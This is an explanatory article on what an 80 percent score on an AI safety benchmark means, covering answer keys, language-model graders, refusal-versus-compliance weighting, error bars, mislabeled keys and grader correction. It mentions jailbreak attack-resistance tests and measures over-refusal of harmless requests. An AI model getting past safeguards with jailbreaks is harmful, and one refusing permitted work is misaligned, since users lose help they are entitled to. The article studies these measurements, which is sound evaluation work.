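# What an 80 percent score on an AI safety benchmark implies

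## What does a safety score of 80 percent count?

A safety benchmark is a standard test of whether an AI system behaves safely. Researchers write a fixed set of test cases, run the system on all of them, mark each result as a pass or a miss, and publish the average, usually as a percentage. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford attempt to standardize such testing, cites a survey that found 102 new safety benchmarks since 2018. By March 2024, evaluators had used only 12 of them on state-of-the-art models. A score of 80 percent can mean quite different things on different benchmarks, mostly because the testers chose to count different things.

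### The parts of a benchmark

An item is one test case, which can be a question, a request, a conversation, or a task for an agent (a model that uses software tools as well as replying). Every item has an answer key, the label or verdict that the benchmark treats as correct. *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), a report by Scale AI, which builds data and tests for AI developers, gives two examples. An analyst at a defense agency asks a model to summarize public reporting on a chemical plant accident, and the key is "answer." The analyst then asks how to cause such an accident, supposedly for a training exercise, and the key is "refuse."

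Keys often come from raters, the people who judge items or responses. A benchmark's builders may show each item to several raters and take the majority verdict as the key. Once the system has responded, a program called the grader decides whether the response passes. On a multiple-choice test the grader only compares letters, but on a test with free-text replies it is usually another language model, which reads the reply and applies a rule. HELM Safety contains both kinds of test. One of its five benchmarks, BBQ, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias, with accuracy as the main measure. The other four use a language model to grade replies.

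The last part is the averaging. If a system passes 800 of 1,000 items, its score is 80 and its failure rate, the share of items that the benchmark scores as wrong or unsafe, is 20 percent. This looks too simple to go wrong, but a good deal depends on what the testers treat as one item. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, recently built a document-reading test (of general ability, not safety) in which a document counts as correct only if all 15 answers about it are right. Suppose a system gets each answer right 98.5 percent of the time and its errors fall independently. Its score on such a test would be

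$$0.985^{15} \approx 0.80.$$

Counting single answers would give a score of 98.5 percent for the same performance. Similarly, a safety test that fails a whole conversation for one bad turn can give a lower score than a test that counts each turn separately.

When a score combines several tests, it also depends on how they are weighted. HELM Safety combines five benchmarks, including SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 plainly unsafe prompts, and BBQ, which has 58,492 questions. If the five count equally in an average, one miss in SimpleSafetyTests lowers the total by 0.2 points, while one miss in BBQ lowers it by about 0.0003 points.

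A safety score is also hard to interpret unless you know which model was tested and with what settings. Scale AI ran Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open model from NVIDIA, on *FORTRESS* (2025), Scale AI's benchmark for national security and public safety risks. Before any additional training, the model's risk score was 25.8 with "thinking" (written reasoning before the reply) switched on and 56.4 with it switched off, where lower is better. This gap of about 30 points is larger than the gap between many rival products.

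### Four numbers that go by the name of safety

Some benchmarks measure how accurately a system judges whether content or conduct is safe. The system reads a message or an account of what somebody did and gives a verdict, and the score is the share of verdicts that match the answer key. WildGuardTest, for example, tests whether a system can recognize harmful content. A wrong verdict may mean that the system judged something harmful to be safe or flagged something innocent. These errors matter a lot if a company uses the system as a content filter. They are only indirect evidence of how the system would respond to a harmful request, since a model can recognize that a request is dangerous and still comply.

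Artificial Analysis dropped WildGuardTest from its Decision Index in November 2026 because of high saturation, meaning scores had bunched near the top. On such a test, 80 would be a weak result. The company also changed the index's scoring so that a right answer earns more than 50 points and a wrong one less than 50, with the exact number depending on the model's confidence. The index still runs from 0 to 100, but a score is no longer the share of questions answered correctly. A model could score 80 by answering every question correctly with moderate confidence, or by answering four-fifths of them correctly with complete confidence in all its answers.

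A safety score can also be the share of a system's own responses that comply with a policy. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) describes a platform that turns written safety policies into adversarial prompts, collects the replies, and has an AI grader score them. Contreras checked the grader against human judgments. A miss here is a reply that breaks the policy, which may require more than a refusal. In OpenAI's scores for mental-health conversations, which are of this kind, a reply can fail because of what it leaves out. Because replies are scored against the policy, a stricter one would produce a lower score from the same replies.

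Attack resistance is the share of attempts that fail to get harmful help out of a system. The attempts are usually jailbreaks, which are requests disguised or reworded to get past the system's training. Publishers often report the share that succeed instead. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so a figure of 20 there would correspond to 80 percent resisted. A miss is a successful attack, and its seriousness depends on how hard the attacker tried, which the percentage does not measure.

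Attack resistance and a plain refusal rate are different measures, though both can come from the same requests. HarmBench contains harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical or biological harm. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the original evaluators wrap the requests in 16 attack methods and grade the responses with their own classifier. The HELM Safety team puts the requests to the model directly and uses a different grader. Both groups can publish a "HarmBench score," but an 80 would be considerably harder to achieve on the original evaluation than on HELM Safety's.

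Finally, some scores are composites, which average several tests. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, publishes a Risk Index that averages six tests of high-risk behavior on a scale from 0 to 100. Lower scores are safer, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, so an 80 would be alarming. A composite also doesn't show how the system did on each test. Five equally weighted tests average 80 if the system scores 80 on all of them, or if it scores 100 on four and 0 on the fifth. A buyer who cares about the subject of the fifth test would want to know which happened.

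### Harmful compliance and needless refusal

A system can score 100 percent on a test that contains only harmful requests by refusing everything. Benchmark builders therefore add harmless requests, ideally ones that resemble the harmful ones. XSTest has 450 prompts and, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. A wrong answer on such a test can mean that the system helped when it should have refused, or that it refused when it should have helped.

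The most recent prominent example is the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which appeared on December 1, 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) presents it as a measure of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines five evaluations. Four are Artificial Analysis' versions of public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA (on cybersecurity), Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA (on over-refusal). The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether models still refuse when users apply common adversarial techniques.

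The index combines two rates. One is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the other is the compliance rate, the share of harmless requests that it answers. Artificial Analysis takes a mean that gives more weight to refusals, and justifies this by the nature of the harms. To see what the weighting does, write $R$ for the refusal rate, $C$ for the compliance rate and $w$ for the weight on refusals. An ordinary weighted mean is then

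$$S = wR + (1-w)C.$$

A cautious system might refuse 95 percent of harmful requests and answer 65 percent of harmless ones, while a permissive system might refuse 65 percent of harmful requests and answer 95 percent of harmless ones. The two-thirds weight in the last column is for illustration and not the index's own figure.

| System | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Score, equal weights | Score, two-thirds on refusals |
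|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95% | 65% | 80 | 85 |
| Permissive | 65% | 95% | 80 | 75 |

With equal weights, the two systems get the same score, even though the cautious one helps with 5 out of 100 harmful requests and the permissive one helps with 35. If refusals get two-thirds of the weight, the cautious system scores ten points higher. In general, the gap is $(2w-1)\times 30$ points, where $w$ is the weight on refusals, so it grows steadily as $w$ increases from one-half.

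The weight also determines how much compliance a developer can trade for refusal and still raise the score. At two-thirds, the developer can give up nearly two points of compliance to gain one point of refusal. That seems sensible when the harmful requests concern chemical weapons, since a needless refusal causes some annoyance and a harmful answer could do great damage. It is much less obviously sensible for questions about medication. Choosing $w$ requires a judgment about how bad each error is, which no measurement can settle, so a reader who would judge differently needs the two rates separately.

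Scale AI's FORTRESS has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless look-alikes, and publishes a separate score for each set. After Scale AI gave Nemotron 3.5 Lightning additional safety training, the model's risk score with thinking on fell from 25.8 to 15.3, while its over-refusal score rose from 8.0 to 12.5 percent. If 100 minus the risk score is treated as a refusal rate, which is only a rough conversion, a combined score with equal weights rises from 83.1 to 86.1. With two-thirds of the weight on refusals of dangerous prompts, it rises from 80.1 to 85.6. The training looks nearly twice as effective under the second weighting, though the model's behavior is the same in both calculations.

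Another result in the same report is close to the permissive system in the table. Scale AI wrote 260 requests to profile people, such as by guessing which job candidates are foreign-born, and paired each with a lawful version that left out the profiling. After training, a second model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, declined 59 percent of the profiling requests and completed 99.8 percent of the lawful ones. The average of the two rates is 79.4 percent. A reader who saw only "79 percent on AI profiling" would probably not guess that the model still complied with about two in five profiling requests.

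### What the index leaves out

Artificial Analysis limited this first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It worked with NVIDIA, Microsoft and other partners on a taxonomy of five risk areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. So far the index covers only offensive hacking from the cybersecurity area, and self-harm, child safety and weapons such as chemical and biological ones from the content area. The company left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends so much on context. It intends to add these areas later.

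Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* evaluation, which the company retired in January 2025, used 1,000 human-written prompts and also concentrated on harms that people universally recognize. Raters will mostly agree on the keys for such harms, so a miss is more likely to be the system's error. But this focus narrows the coverage, so a model could score 80, or 100, on the Safety Index and still be badly biased. The restriction also helps less with the harmless half of the test, because people who agree completely that nobody should help build a nerve agent may still disagree about how much toxicology a model should explain to a student.

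Developers often surround a model with filters that screen incoming requests and outgoing replies, as *FORTRESS* notes in its survey of safeguards. For its index, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, where such filters may be running. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on local machines without safety classifiers. The company reasons that a motivated wrongdoer would encounter each kind of model this way, which seems right, because a person who has downloaded a model can leave the filter off. The difference affects comparisons between models, because an 80 for a proprietary model may describe the model together with its filters, while an 80 for an open-weight model describes the model alone.

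### What the missing 20 points consist of

So far the discussion has taken each miss at face value. Some misses, though, are the benchmark's fault, and some are nobody's. When a system scores 80 on a benchmark of 1,000 items, the 200 misses divide as follows:

$$\text{misses} = \text{real failures} + \text{wrong keys} + \text{grader mistakes} + \text{contested items}.$$

A real failure is a response that the benchmark rightly counts as unsafe (or, in a test with a harmless half, as needlessly unhelpful). A wrong key contradicts the benchmark's own rules. If the analyst's request for a summary of accident reports had the key "refuse," a model that wrote the summary would lose a point for doing the right thing. Researchers call such errors label noise. A grader mistake occurs when the key is right but the grader misreads the response, for example because a firm refusal repeats alarming words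 from the request. A contested item is one on which competent raters who understand the rules still disagree, so the key records the majority view.

One miss can fit two of these descriptions, so an auditor needs to check for them in a set order. A reasonable order is to check whether competent raters agree about the item, then whether the answer key matches their verdict, and then whether the grader applied the key correctly. A miss that passes all three checks is a real failure.

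The mix of errors and disagreement probably varies with the kind of score. Grading a multiple-choice test leaves almost no room for error, so its spurious misses come mainly from mistakes in the answer key and disagreement about the right answer. In an attack test built on flagrantly harmful requests, hardly anyone disputes that the system should refuse, and most of the doubt is about whether the grader can tell if a long, evasive reply gave real help. A test of compliance with a detailed written policy can have all of these problems.

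As an invented example, suppose an audit of the 200 misses finds 120 real failures, 30 wrong keys, 20 grader mistakes and 30 contested items. The system then really failed on 12 percent of the items, rather than 20 percent. But an audit of only the misses can only lower the failure count. A lenient grader can also pass an unsafe reply, and a wrong key can reward one. If 16 of the 800 passes were failures of this kind, the system really failed on 136 items, or 13.6 percent.

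## How far is 80 percent from guessing, and how exact is the figure?

A reader can estimate what a system would have scored by guessing or by giving the same answer every time, and how much a score of 80 percent would have changed if the testers had written different items. Both estimates take a few lines of arithmetic and don't require examining the items the system got wrong. Publishers often leave them to the reader.

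### The score a guesser would get

On yes/no items with equal numbers of each answer, a coin flip scores 50 on average. On items with four options, random picking scores 25. To see how far a system got beyond that, imagine that it knows the answer to a share $k$ of the items and guesses the rest, with a chance $g$ of guessing right. Its expected score $s$ is then

$$s = k + (1-k)g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s-g}{1-g}.$$

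For a score of 80, $k$ is $(0.80-0.50)/0.50 = 0.60$ on the yes/no items and $(0.80-0.25)/0.75 \approx 0.73$ on the four-option items. In the yes/no case, the system knew 60 of every 100 answers and guessed half of the other 40 correctly. Real systems don't divide so neatly into knowing and guessing, since a model may rule out two of four options and then pick between the rest. But $k$ still works as a measure of distance: 80 is 60 percent of the way from guessing to perfect on one test and 73 percent of the way on the other. (Statisticians use a similar correction for agreement between raters.)

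Free-text tests have no options to pick from, so the natural comparison is a system that responds without reading the request. On a test with only harmful requests, a program that refuses everything scores 100, so a model with an 80 does worse. If the test also has harmless requests, and the score is the equal-weight average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, that program scores 50. With two-thirds of the weight on refusals, it scores 67, and a model with an 80 is only 40 percent of the way from blanket refusal to a perfect score.

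### When most of the items have the same answer

Suppose a content filter has to sort 1,000 messages, of which 800 are safe and 200 are unsafe. A filter that always answers "safe" scores 80 percent, although it misses every unsafe message. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the safe messages and its accuracy on the unsafe messages, is $(100+0)/2 = 50$ percent.

Any filter that pays no attention to the messages will average 50 on this measure, whatever the mix. If it answers "safe" at random with probability $p$, it is right about a share $p$ of the safe messages and $1-p$ of the unsafe ones, and the mean of those is always one-half. Three filters with the same ordinary score show how much the mix can hide:

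| Filter | Right on 800 safe messages | Right on 200 unsafe messages | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "safe" | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Equally good at both | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Flags too much | 75% | 100% | 80% | 87.5% |

The filter in the last row catches every unsafe message and wrongly flags 200 safe ones. Balanced accuracy ranks it highest because it gives accuracy on safe and unsafe messages equal weight. That weighting is a judgment about harms, like the choice of $w$ in a combined safety index. Without the two separate accuracies, an 80 on a classification test could come from any of the three filters. The proportion of unsafe messages in the test set may also be quite different from the proportion in real use, which changes how often a flagged message is really unsafe.

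### Sampling error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items on a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of items that the testers could have written. The published score is an estimate of the system's average over the whole pool, which is what a reader wants to know.

The size of the likely error follows from the fact that each item scores either 1 or 0. If the system passes a share $p$ of the pool, the variance of one item's score (the average squared distance from $p$) is

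$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Averaging $n$ independent items divides the variance by $n$. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the published score and the pool average:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.80$, the standard error is $0.4/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of items. When $n$ is reasonably large, the published score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the pool average about 95 percent of the time, so the usual 95 percent confidence interval is the score plus or minus $0.784/\sqrt{n}$.

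| Items | Margin around a score of 80 | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 7.8 points | 72.2 to 87.8 |
| 400 | ± 3.9 points | 76.1 to 83.9 |
| 1,000 | ± 2.5 points | 77.5 to 82.5 |
| 10,000 | ± 0.8 points | 79.2 to 80.8 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many items. An 80 on SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 prompts, could reflect a pool average anywhere from the low seventies to the high eighties. For BBQ, which has 58,492 questions, the same formula gives a margin of 0.3 points, but many of those questions are closely related, so the true margin is probably wider.

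The formula works well for scores around 80 percent but badly near 0 or 100. For example, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08 percent of harmless requests, plus or minus 0.09 percentage points. That interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a refusal rate.

The interval also applies only to the imaginary pool the items were drawn from, which may be narrow. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1 percent used random sampling for at least part of their item selection. Another 12.3 percent relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. If a team collects jailbreaks from one online forum, the interval describes how the system would do on more jailbreaks from that forum, and it may be a poor guide to how the system would do on jailbreaks in general.

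### Related items and repeated runs

The calculation so far is valid only if the items are independent, and safety items often aren't. A team may write 100 scenarios and then produce ten variants of each by changing the user's name, the language or the cover story, for a total of 1,000 items. A model that fails one variant will probably fail the others too. In the extreme case, where a model always passes or fails all ten variants together, the test contains only 100 independent pieces of evidence, and the margin is 7.8 points instead of 2.5.

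Miller corrects for this with a method from the social sciences, clustered standard errors. Write $d_i$ for the score of item $i$ minus the overall score. Then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{related pairs}} d_i\, d_j,$$

where the sum takes in every pair of items from the same group. At a score of 80, a pair of misses contributes 0.64 to the sum, a pair of passes contributes 0.04, and a pair with one of each contributes −0.16. If the items in a group have nothing to do with one another, these contributions cancel out on average. If misses come in bunches, the total is positive and the interval widens. For equal groups of $m$ items with correlation $\rho$ between members, the margin grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. With ten variants per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9 and the margin of 2.5 points becomes 4.8.

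Miller measured the effect for Anthropic models on three tests of general ability. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10. So the correction can be large or almost negligible, and a reader can't tell which from the number of items alone.

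Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a safety test of whether the model would assist with covert influence campaigns. Anthropic wrote 16 scenarios and generated ten conversations from each. For a score of 80 percent on these 160 conversations, the margin of error would be 6.2 points if conversations from the same scenario were unrelated, and 19.6 points if they always ended the same way. The actual margin lies between the two, and calculating it would require the results for each scenario.

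Language models usually answer with some randomness, so testers may run each item several times and average the results. This reduces the variation due to random answers, but not the variation due to which items the testers wrote. Miller gives an example in which the chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Running every item twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and four runs reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. A team that runs 100 items ten times each and then puts $n = 1{,}000$ into the standard error formula will therefore usually report too narrow an interval. The correct method is to average the runs for each item first, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

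Some testers reduce the randomness in a model's answers by lowering a setting called temperature. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to study the model at the low setting, because the change can alter the score. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from one-third to 1 across a set of true/false items, it averages 67 percent at the normal setting. At zero temperature it always gives its likelier answer, so its score rises to 75 percent.

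### Comparing two systems

If an older model scores 80 and a newer one 83 on the same 1,000 items, the obvious approach is to combine their standard errors:

$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}.$$

This gives a margin of 3.4 points around a gap of 3, so the newer model's lead could easily be chance. But the calculation doesn't use the fact that both models were tested on the same items, and that hard items tend to be hard for both. A better method is to subtract the scores item by item and calculate the standard error of those differences, so that items on which the two models did equally well contribute nothing to the gap.

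Suppose both models pass 780 items and both fail 150. The newer model alone passes 50, and the older model alone passes 20. The gap is $(50-20)/1{,}000$, or 3 points, and its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{(50+20) - (50-20)^2/1{,}000}}{1{,}000} \approx 0.0083.$$

With pairing, the margin is 1.6 points and the interval for the gap runs from 1.4 to 4.6, so the improvement is very unlikely to be chance. If the models' misses had been unrelated, one model would have been right and the other wrong on about 302 items instead of 70, and the margin would have been 3.4 points, the same as without pairing. Pairing narrows the margin more when the models tend to miss the same items, which Miller expects even of unrelated models. A reader needs the item-level results to calculate the paired margin, or at least needs the publisher to report one calculated from them.

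Miller also calculates how large a test must be to detect a given gap. To detect a 3-point difference 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a test needs about 969 independent items. Most safety tests would need more, because this figure leaves out randomness in the answers. Under Miller's assumptions about that randomness, the same formula gives about 3,900 items if each model answers each item once. With 198 items, the smallest gap the test would reliably detect is 13.2 points, or 7.5 points if each model answers every item ten times. These figures are for scores around 50, and a test with scores around 80 could be somewhat smaller.

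Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses the phrase "within the margin of error" for election-integrity results slightly below those of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. Such a result is compatible with no change or with a real decline too small for the test to detect. How large a decline could go unnoticed depends on the number of items in the test.

### How often publishers print an interval

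Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0 percent of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They started with 46,114 conference articles from 2018 to 2024, narrowed them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts review those that remained. The percentage is somewhat uncertain. When the team reviewed 46 of the papers twice, chance-corrected agreement averaged a moderate 0.524 across the categorical questions. Their sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and only 8.1 percent of the benchmarks concerned alignment. But even if the true figure were twice as high, most benchmark papers would still compare models without any statement of uncertainty.

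A reported difference can be more than noise even if no confidence interval was published, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, points out. A 20-point gap on 1,000 independent items, for example, is far too large to be sampling error. A reader can work out a rough margin of error from the score and the number of items, but it will usually be too narrow if the items are related.

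Some developers, including Anthropic, publish margins of error. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent (± 0.73) of harmful requests when tested without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives a model. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34 percent (± 0.16), about 1.7 points higher. If these margins are 95 percent intervals, the margin on that gap is about 0.75 points, so random variation is unlikely to explain it.

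The margin covers only that luck, though. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details in the name of reducing harm. The grader flagged many of these replies even though they discouraged drug use. A more lenient grader would have passed some of them, and the score could have risen by more than 0.73 points. The score also depends on the system prompt. With the one from Anthropic's consumer app, the same model scored 99.53 percent (± 0.08).

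Unlike sampling error, the error from wrong answer keys and mistaken graders also doesn't shrink as items are added. Suppose a system should score 82.5, but the grader wrongly fails 3 percent of its good replies and makes no other mistakes. The system will score about 80. With 1,000 items, the interval is 77.5 to 82.5, which just includes the correct score. With 100,000 items, the interval narrows to 79.75 to 80.25, well below 82.5.

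## How high could a faultless system score if some keys or graders are wrong?

A faultless system scores 100 only if every answer key is right and the grader reads every response correctly. If 10 percent of the keys on a yes/no test are wrong, it scores about 90, because its correct answers to those items are marked wrong. The noise ceiling is the highest score a faultless system could be expected to get. Grader mistakes and disagreement among raters also lower it.

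### The ceiling set by wrong keys

Suppose a share $e$ of the keys is wrong, and the wrong ones fall at random, so the system does equally well on items with right and wrong keys. Let $A$ be its true accuracy, the share of items it really gets right. The system can earn a point by giving the right answer when the key is right, which happens on a share $A(1-e)$ of the items. It can also earn one by giving the wrong answer when the key is wrong, since a yes/no item has only one wrong answer for the two to share. That adds $(1-A)e$, so the expected score is

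$$s = A(1-e) + (1-A)e, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad A = \frac{s-e}{1-2e}.$$

A faultless system ($A = 1$) would score $1-e$, which is the ceiling. If 10 percent of the keys are wrong, a score of 80 percent implies a true accuracy of $(0.80-0.10)/0.80 = 0.875$. On 1,000 items, the system would match about 788 of the 900 correct keys and, by luck, about 12 of the 100 wrong ones.

| Wrong keys | Score of a faultless system | True accuracy behind a score of 80 |
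|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 80% |
| 2% | 98 | 81.3% |
| 5% | 95 | 83.3% |
| 10% | 90 | 87.5% |
| 15% | 85 | 92.9% |
| 20% | 80 | 100% |

In the last row, a faultless system scores 80. Wrong keys also bring systems' scores closer together, because they multiply every true gap by $1-2e$. With 10 percent wrong keys, a true difference of 5 points appears as 4, and the margin of 2.5 points around a score of 80 on 1,000 items becomes 3.1 points around the true accuracy.

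On items with several options, a system that errs will often pick a different wrong answer from the one in the key. If it never matches a wrong key, the formula becomes $A = s/(1-e)$, which gives 88.9 percent instead of 87.5. The number of options therefore matters much less than whether the wrong keys are randomly distributed.

### Wrong keys that don't fall at random

Write $R$ for the share of items on which the system is right and the key is wrong, and $W$ for the share on which the system is wrong and a wrong key agrees with it. Whatever the pattern of errors,

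$$A = s + R - W.$$

If a system scores 80 percent on a yes/no test with 10 percent wrong keys, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent. If the wrong keys are random, it is about 87.5 percent, because a system that is usually right loses more points to wrong keys than it gains. But wrong keys probably cluster on hard items, since whatever confused the raters may also confuse the system. If half of them are on items the system gets wrong, the gains and losses cancel and the true accuracy is 80 percent, so the random-error estimate is 7.5 points too high.

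Errors can also follow a rule. For example, raters might mark "refuse" on every request that names a nerve agent, including a historian's question about a treaty. A system that reacts to the same words will score higher on those items than one that correctly answers the historian. If developers train a system on data with the same mistakes, it can score above the ceiling. For a score of 95 percent with an estimated 10 percent of keys wrong, the formula gives an impossible true accuracy of 106 percent. Either the estimate of $e$ is too high or the system shares some of the keys' mistakes.

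### How many keys are wrong?

The classic measurement of label errors predates today's language models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm compared each label with a trained model's predictions and flagged suspicious labels. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them for two very large sets, and a label counted as an error if fewer than three workers endorsed it. The error rate averaged at least 3.3 percent across the ten sets, and ranged from 0.15 percent for a set of handwritten digits to 10.12 percent for a very large set of sketches.

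These are lower bounds, because the crowd workers saw only what the algorithm had flagged. When experts examined unflagged photographs from ImageNet, a standard image test, they found problems in 16 percent, which raised the estimate for the whole set from about 6 to about 20 percent. I would not use that 20 percent in the formula, though.

Only 3.2 percent of the unflagged photographs had a clearly better label. Most of the others showed both the labeled object and something else, so they had no single right answer.

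Northcutt and colleagues also found that the errors followed patterns. A tiger, for example, is more likely to be mislabeled "cheetah" than "CD player". Strong models had learned these patterns. The researchers compared 34 image models on the ImageNet photographs whose labels had a clear correction. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Correcting the labels barely changed the rankings on the full test, because these photographs made up only about 3 percent of it.

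Error rates can be far higher when a language model helps write the keys. MedCalc-Bench, which is not a safety benchmark, asks models to calculate clinical risk scores from patient notes. To produce the answer keys, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note and scripts calculated the answers from them. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited all 1,047 test keys. They had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check each key and its derivation five times, and they flagged the 279 keys (26.6 percent) in which at least four checks found a clinically meaningful error. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused hemoglobin with albumin. In another, the question called for a high-blood-sugar correction in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

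The same model then recalculated every answer without seeing the old key, which put the share of likely wrong keys at 27.3 percent, but two estimates from one model aren't independent. As a better check, physicians worked out 50 answers themselves, mostly without seeing either key. They agreed with the new key on 37 items and with the old one on 10. The team had picked these 50 from the largest disagreements and assigned one physician to each, so the result supports the new keys over the old ones but doesn't confirm all 279 flags.

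The audit can also be used to test the ceiling formula. The recalculation produced high-confidence new keys for 887 items, and 286 of them conflicted with the old keys. A system that matched every new key would therefore score about 68 percent on the old ones. Four leading models, tested in early 2026, scored between 62.5 and 69.4 percent on the old keys. Those scores are about as high as a faultless system could get, even though they look mediocre.

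The models scored 16 to 23 points higher on the new keys, which puts them between 78 and 93 percent. The random-error formula, $A = s/(1-e)$, gives 92 to 102 percent. These estimates are too high, probably because many of the wrong keys were on items that the models also found hard, or because the models sometimes made the same mistake as the key.

Wrong keys can also harm a model if developers train on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, in the same way, except that they rewarded one for matching the old keys and the other for matching the new ones. Late in training, the copy trained on the old keys averaged 38.4 percent on the physicians' 50 items, and the other averaged 51.9 percent.

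### Correcting for a mistaken grader

A wrong key is the same for every system that takes the test, whereas a grader's mistakes depend on how each system words its replies. They need a separate correction, which uses two rates. The grader's sensitivity $d$ is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is $F$, the observed failure rate is

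$$p = dF + f(1-F), \qquad\text{so}\qquad F = \frac{p-f}{d-f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model graders. If the grader errs equally often in both directions, the estimator has the same form as the formula for wrong keys.

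Suppose a benchmark reports a 2 percent failure rate and its grader has a 2 percent false-alarm rate. On 1,000 responses from a faultless system, that grader would flag about 20, which is enough to produce the reported rate. The best estimate is therefore that the system never failed, whatever the grader's sensitivity. Because of sampling error, though, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 percent if the sensitivity is 90 percent. Similarly, a false-alarm rate of half a percent could account for every failure recorded in the 99.53 percent score that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1 with its consumer system prompt.

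The correction's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the estimates of $d$ and $f$, which come from responses that both people and the grader have judged. If a grader wrongly flags 2 of 100 acceptable responses, the 95 percent interval for its false-alarm rate is about 0.2 to 7 percent. A developer who wants to distinguish a 1 percent failure rate from zero needs people to judge far more than 100 responses.

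*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that take audio input, provides real figures to work with. Its grader wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 responses that people judged safe and missed 3 of the 186 they judged unsafe, so $f$ is 13.7 percent and $d$ is 98.4 percent. All 43 false alarms had the same form: a clear refusal followed by harmless material on the same topic, such as an explanation of the danger. With this grader, a faultless system would score about 86. If a system scored 80, its true failure rate would be

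$$F = \frac{0.200-0.137}{0.984-0.137} \approx 0.074,$$

which corresponds to a corrected score of about 92.6.

The corrected score is also less exact than the raw one. If $m_1$ is the number of unsafe responses used to check the grader and $m_0$ the number of safe ones, its standard error is approximately

$$SE = \frac{1}{d-f}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + F^2\,\frac{d(1-d)}{m_1} + (1-F)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}}.$$

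For a test of 1,000 items, the margin grows from 2.5 points to 5.1. Most of the larger margin comes from the last term, so checking the grader on more safe responses would narrow it more than adding test items.

A lenient grader can raise a score instead. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader that passes 30 percent of bad answers and fails 10 percent of good ones. A system that is right 60 percent of the time would score 66, and one that is right 90 percent of the time would score 84. The two kinds of error cancel when a system is right 75 percent of the time. A reader who knows only that a grader is imperfect therefore can't tell which way to adjust the score.

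### How closely safety graders match people

Recent measurements of how often graders agree with people vary widely, mostly because the researchers gave the graders different material. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the grader had a reference summary of the expected unsafe answer and only had to decide whether a response matched it. Over 100 examples, it agreed with one human annotator 95 percent of the time and with the other 96 percent, while the annotators agreed with each other 97 percent of the time. *Chain of Risk* (2026) tested a harder judgment, severity on a five-point scale, with two language-model graders and three people. In a sample of only 80 examples, graders and people gave models' written reasoning exactly the same rating 84.7 percent of the time, and people matched each other 80.9 percent of the time.

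Grader agreement of 95 percent may not be enough to measure a system that rarely fails. If the grader erred equally often on safe and unsafe responses, a faultless system would still show a 5 percent failure rate.

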